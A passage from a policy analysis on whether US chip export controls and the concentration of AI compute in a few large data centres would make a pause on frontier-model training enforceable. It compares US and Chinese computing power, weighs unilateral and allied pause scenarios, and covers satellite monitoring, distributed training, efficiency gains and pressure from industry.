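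This example compares two sites rather than two countries. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2. China also has Nvidia chips, and the United States has many other large sites.

### Three possible pauses

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If the United States strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and renting and stopped selling H200 chips to China, it would have about twelve times as much.

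#### The United States pauses alone

Chinese developers would keep training with whatever chips they had. A run that takes 90 days on a tenth of America's computing power would take 540 days on a tenth of China's if America has six times as much, and 1,080 days if it has twelve times as much. Export controls could therefore determine whether an American pause gained one extra year or nearly three, though better methods would shorten both.

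According to Rhodium, supporters of tighter controls argue that America can safely slow its own development only if China slows down at the same time. The figures support their case. A pause combined with generous chip sales to China would be self-defeating, because American companies might buy fewer chips for training and Nvidia would look for other customers, much as Canadian mines did when Americans stopped buying asbestos. The surplus might be small, since companies would still want chips to serve their customers, but even 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output would give China 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire production.

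American companies' own foreign sites would be the main route for relocation, unless the pause law followed the companies abroad.

#### A country with little computing power pauses

If Britain or France paused alone, it probably wouldn't delay the first dangerous system, since an American or Chinese company would most likely have built it anyway. Relocation would also be easy for a London developer that already rents American data centres, because it has no chips to move and could send its engineers to California or let them work from London. The country might still have good reasons to pause, such as setting an example or protecting people near a dangerous experiment.

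A Dutch ban on training frontier models would change almost nothing, because the Netherlands trains hardly any. But the country could slow the growth of AI computing nearly everywhere if it stopped ASML from selling and servicing its machines, which are used to make the chips that every AI developer needs.

#### The United States pauses with the chipmaking states

If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in a pause, developers outside the group could no longer count on new supplies of the best chips, or of the memory and machines needed to make them. The group would also include several places where an American company might want to build. Developers in China would be left with the chips they already had and whatever Huawei could make. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output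 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

How long this would hold depends mostly on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the American lead in 2030 is seventeenfold if production grows slowly and only fivefold if it grows quickly. The allies would also lose a lot of money. TSMC and ASML are much more important to their countries than asbestos was to Canada, so the United States might have to compensate them, as rich countries paid poorer ones to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

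### Whether concentration makes a pause enforceable

Concentration may lower the risk of offshoring by making a pause easier to enforce. A government can't watch every programmer, but it can watch a few chip suppliers, the handful of companies that own most of the chips, and some dozens of enormous buildings. Sites this large are also expensive. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and only a few companies and governments could afford one with 14 times its capacity.

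Data centres are hard to hide even from outsiders, and inspectors with legal powers could learn far more. Cottier and Bye studied the data centres at Horinger using satellite photographs and public documents. They estimated how much electricity the computers in each building could use from the number, type and size of its cooling units. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In some images, turning fans had left coloured smudges, a sign that the building was in use.

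Satellite photographs can't distinguish a data centre that is training a new model from one that is running an existing model for customers. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres, or trustworthy records of what the chips are doing.

Critics raise several further problems.

An export ban can't bring back chips that are already abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that data centres with American chips give Chinese models a way to spread. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could win customers abroad without needing Chinese chips to serve them. Epoch AI notes that many chips belong to companies that don't develop frontier models. Some of these companies could rent out their chips for training.

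Data-centre owners want to buy new chips every year, so a government that controls the supply can threaten to take away their place in the queue if they serve certain customers. The November rule puts pressure on existing contracts in this way. The threat has no effect on the owner of a data centre in China who no longer expects to get American chips.

A second reply is that old chips soon become a small part of the total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows as fast, chips that make up 10% of it today will make up 4% in a year and 1.6% in two. But their share matters only in a race to build the most capable model. Better methods let the same chips train a more capable model each year, so a fixed number of them could eventually be enough to build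 something dangerous.

TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is an advance, because SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had earlier found that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware and that an attempt to use Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model.

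DeepSeek's announcement is about running a finished model, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can support frontier training. But each Huawei chip that serves customers frees a better chip for training. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese developers can train on Chinese chips if they have to, at a higher cost. The stronger reply is that Huawei still makes only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, even after nearly doubling its production of AI chips in 2026.

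If developers could train a frontier model across many small data centres, inspectors would have no huge building to look for. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that connects 40 cities and supposedly works 98% as efficiently as a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and its article doesn't establish that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

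Even perfect connections between data centres wouldn't give a developer more chips. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If each of the three had 81,000 H100-equivalents and they worked together perfectly, the 90-day run would take about 420 days. Spreading the work would therefore help a developer that had enough chips but needed to hide them. For that reason, American regulators already add together the capacity of linked data centres when they apply the November threshold.

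**More efficient methods.** As training methods become more efficient, a pause that prohibits training runs above a fixed size will cover fewer of the dangerous ones. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 each year, the government would have to lower the limit by 60% every year to stop developers from reaching the same capability. After five years the limit would be about 1% of the original, and many more companies and universities would have enough chips to exceed it. Enforcement through chips is therefore much better suited to a pause of a few years than to a permanent ban. A government could keep it effective for longer by restricting the publication of new methods, but these are much harder to contain than chips.

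**Self-reliance in China.** Opponents of controls, including Huang, argue that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to make its own sooner. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Controls surely make Chinese developers keener to buy from Huawei. But in 2014, well before the American restrictions, China adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry, and it would probably pursue that policy whatever America did. The claim that controls only cause delay is also a weak objection to using them in a pause, since delay is the purpose of a pause.

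Selling chips freely could undermine a pause much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### When governments choose to use a chokepoint

Suppliers have strong reasons to keep selling. In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". A ban on sales to China would cost Nvidia's shareholders money, and it would also cost the Treasury, because the government now takes a share of those sales.

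Britain was in a similar position with Innospec's lead additive and never stopped the exports. The United States has gone further with chips, repeatedly blocking sales Nvidia wanted to make, but it has also repeatedly allowed them again. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control agency, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A chokepoint does little to help enforce a pause if the officials in charge of it are trying to increase exports.

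China can also restrict exports that American companies need. In 2025 the United States told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. A government that restricted chips during a pause would have to expect similar pressure, which Innospec's customers could not put on Britain, and decide in advance how much it was willing to bear.

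Congress could make the controls harder to bargain away by writing them into law, as the AI Overwatch Act would do for Blackwell chips. Restrictions that depend on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies would still need the cooperation of those countries' governments. American law can apply to the companies because of the technology they use, but under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This suggests that officials don't expect legal authority over the companies to be enough.

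Waiting also does more harm with chips than it did with lead. No serious rival to Innospec appeared, so Britain could have stopped the exports in 2003 or in 2010 with much the same effect on the remaining buyers. China, by contrast, is building the factories that would make it independent of foreign suppliers. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Huawei's weaker processors would still keep its total output far behind Nvidia's, but restrictions on memory, now the tightest limit on Chinese production, would be much less effective.
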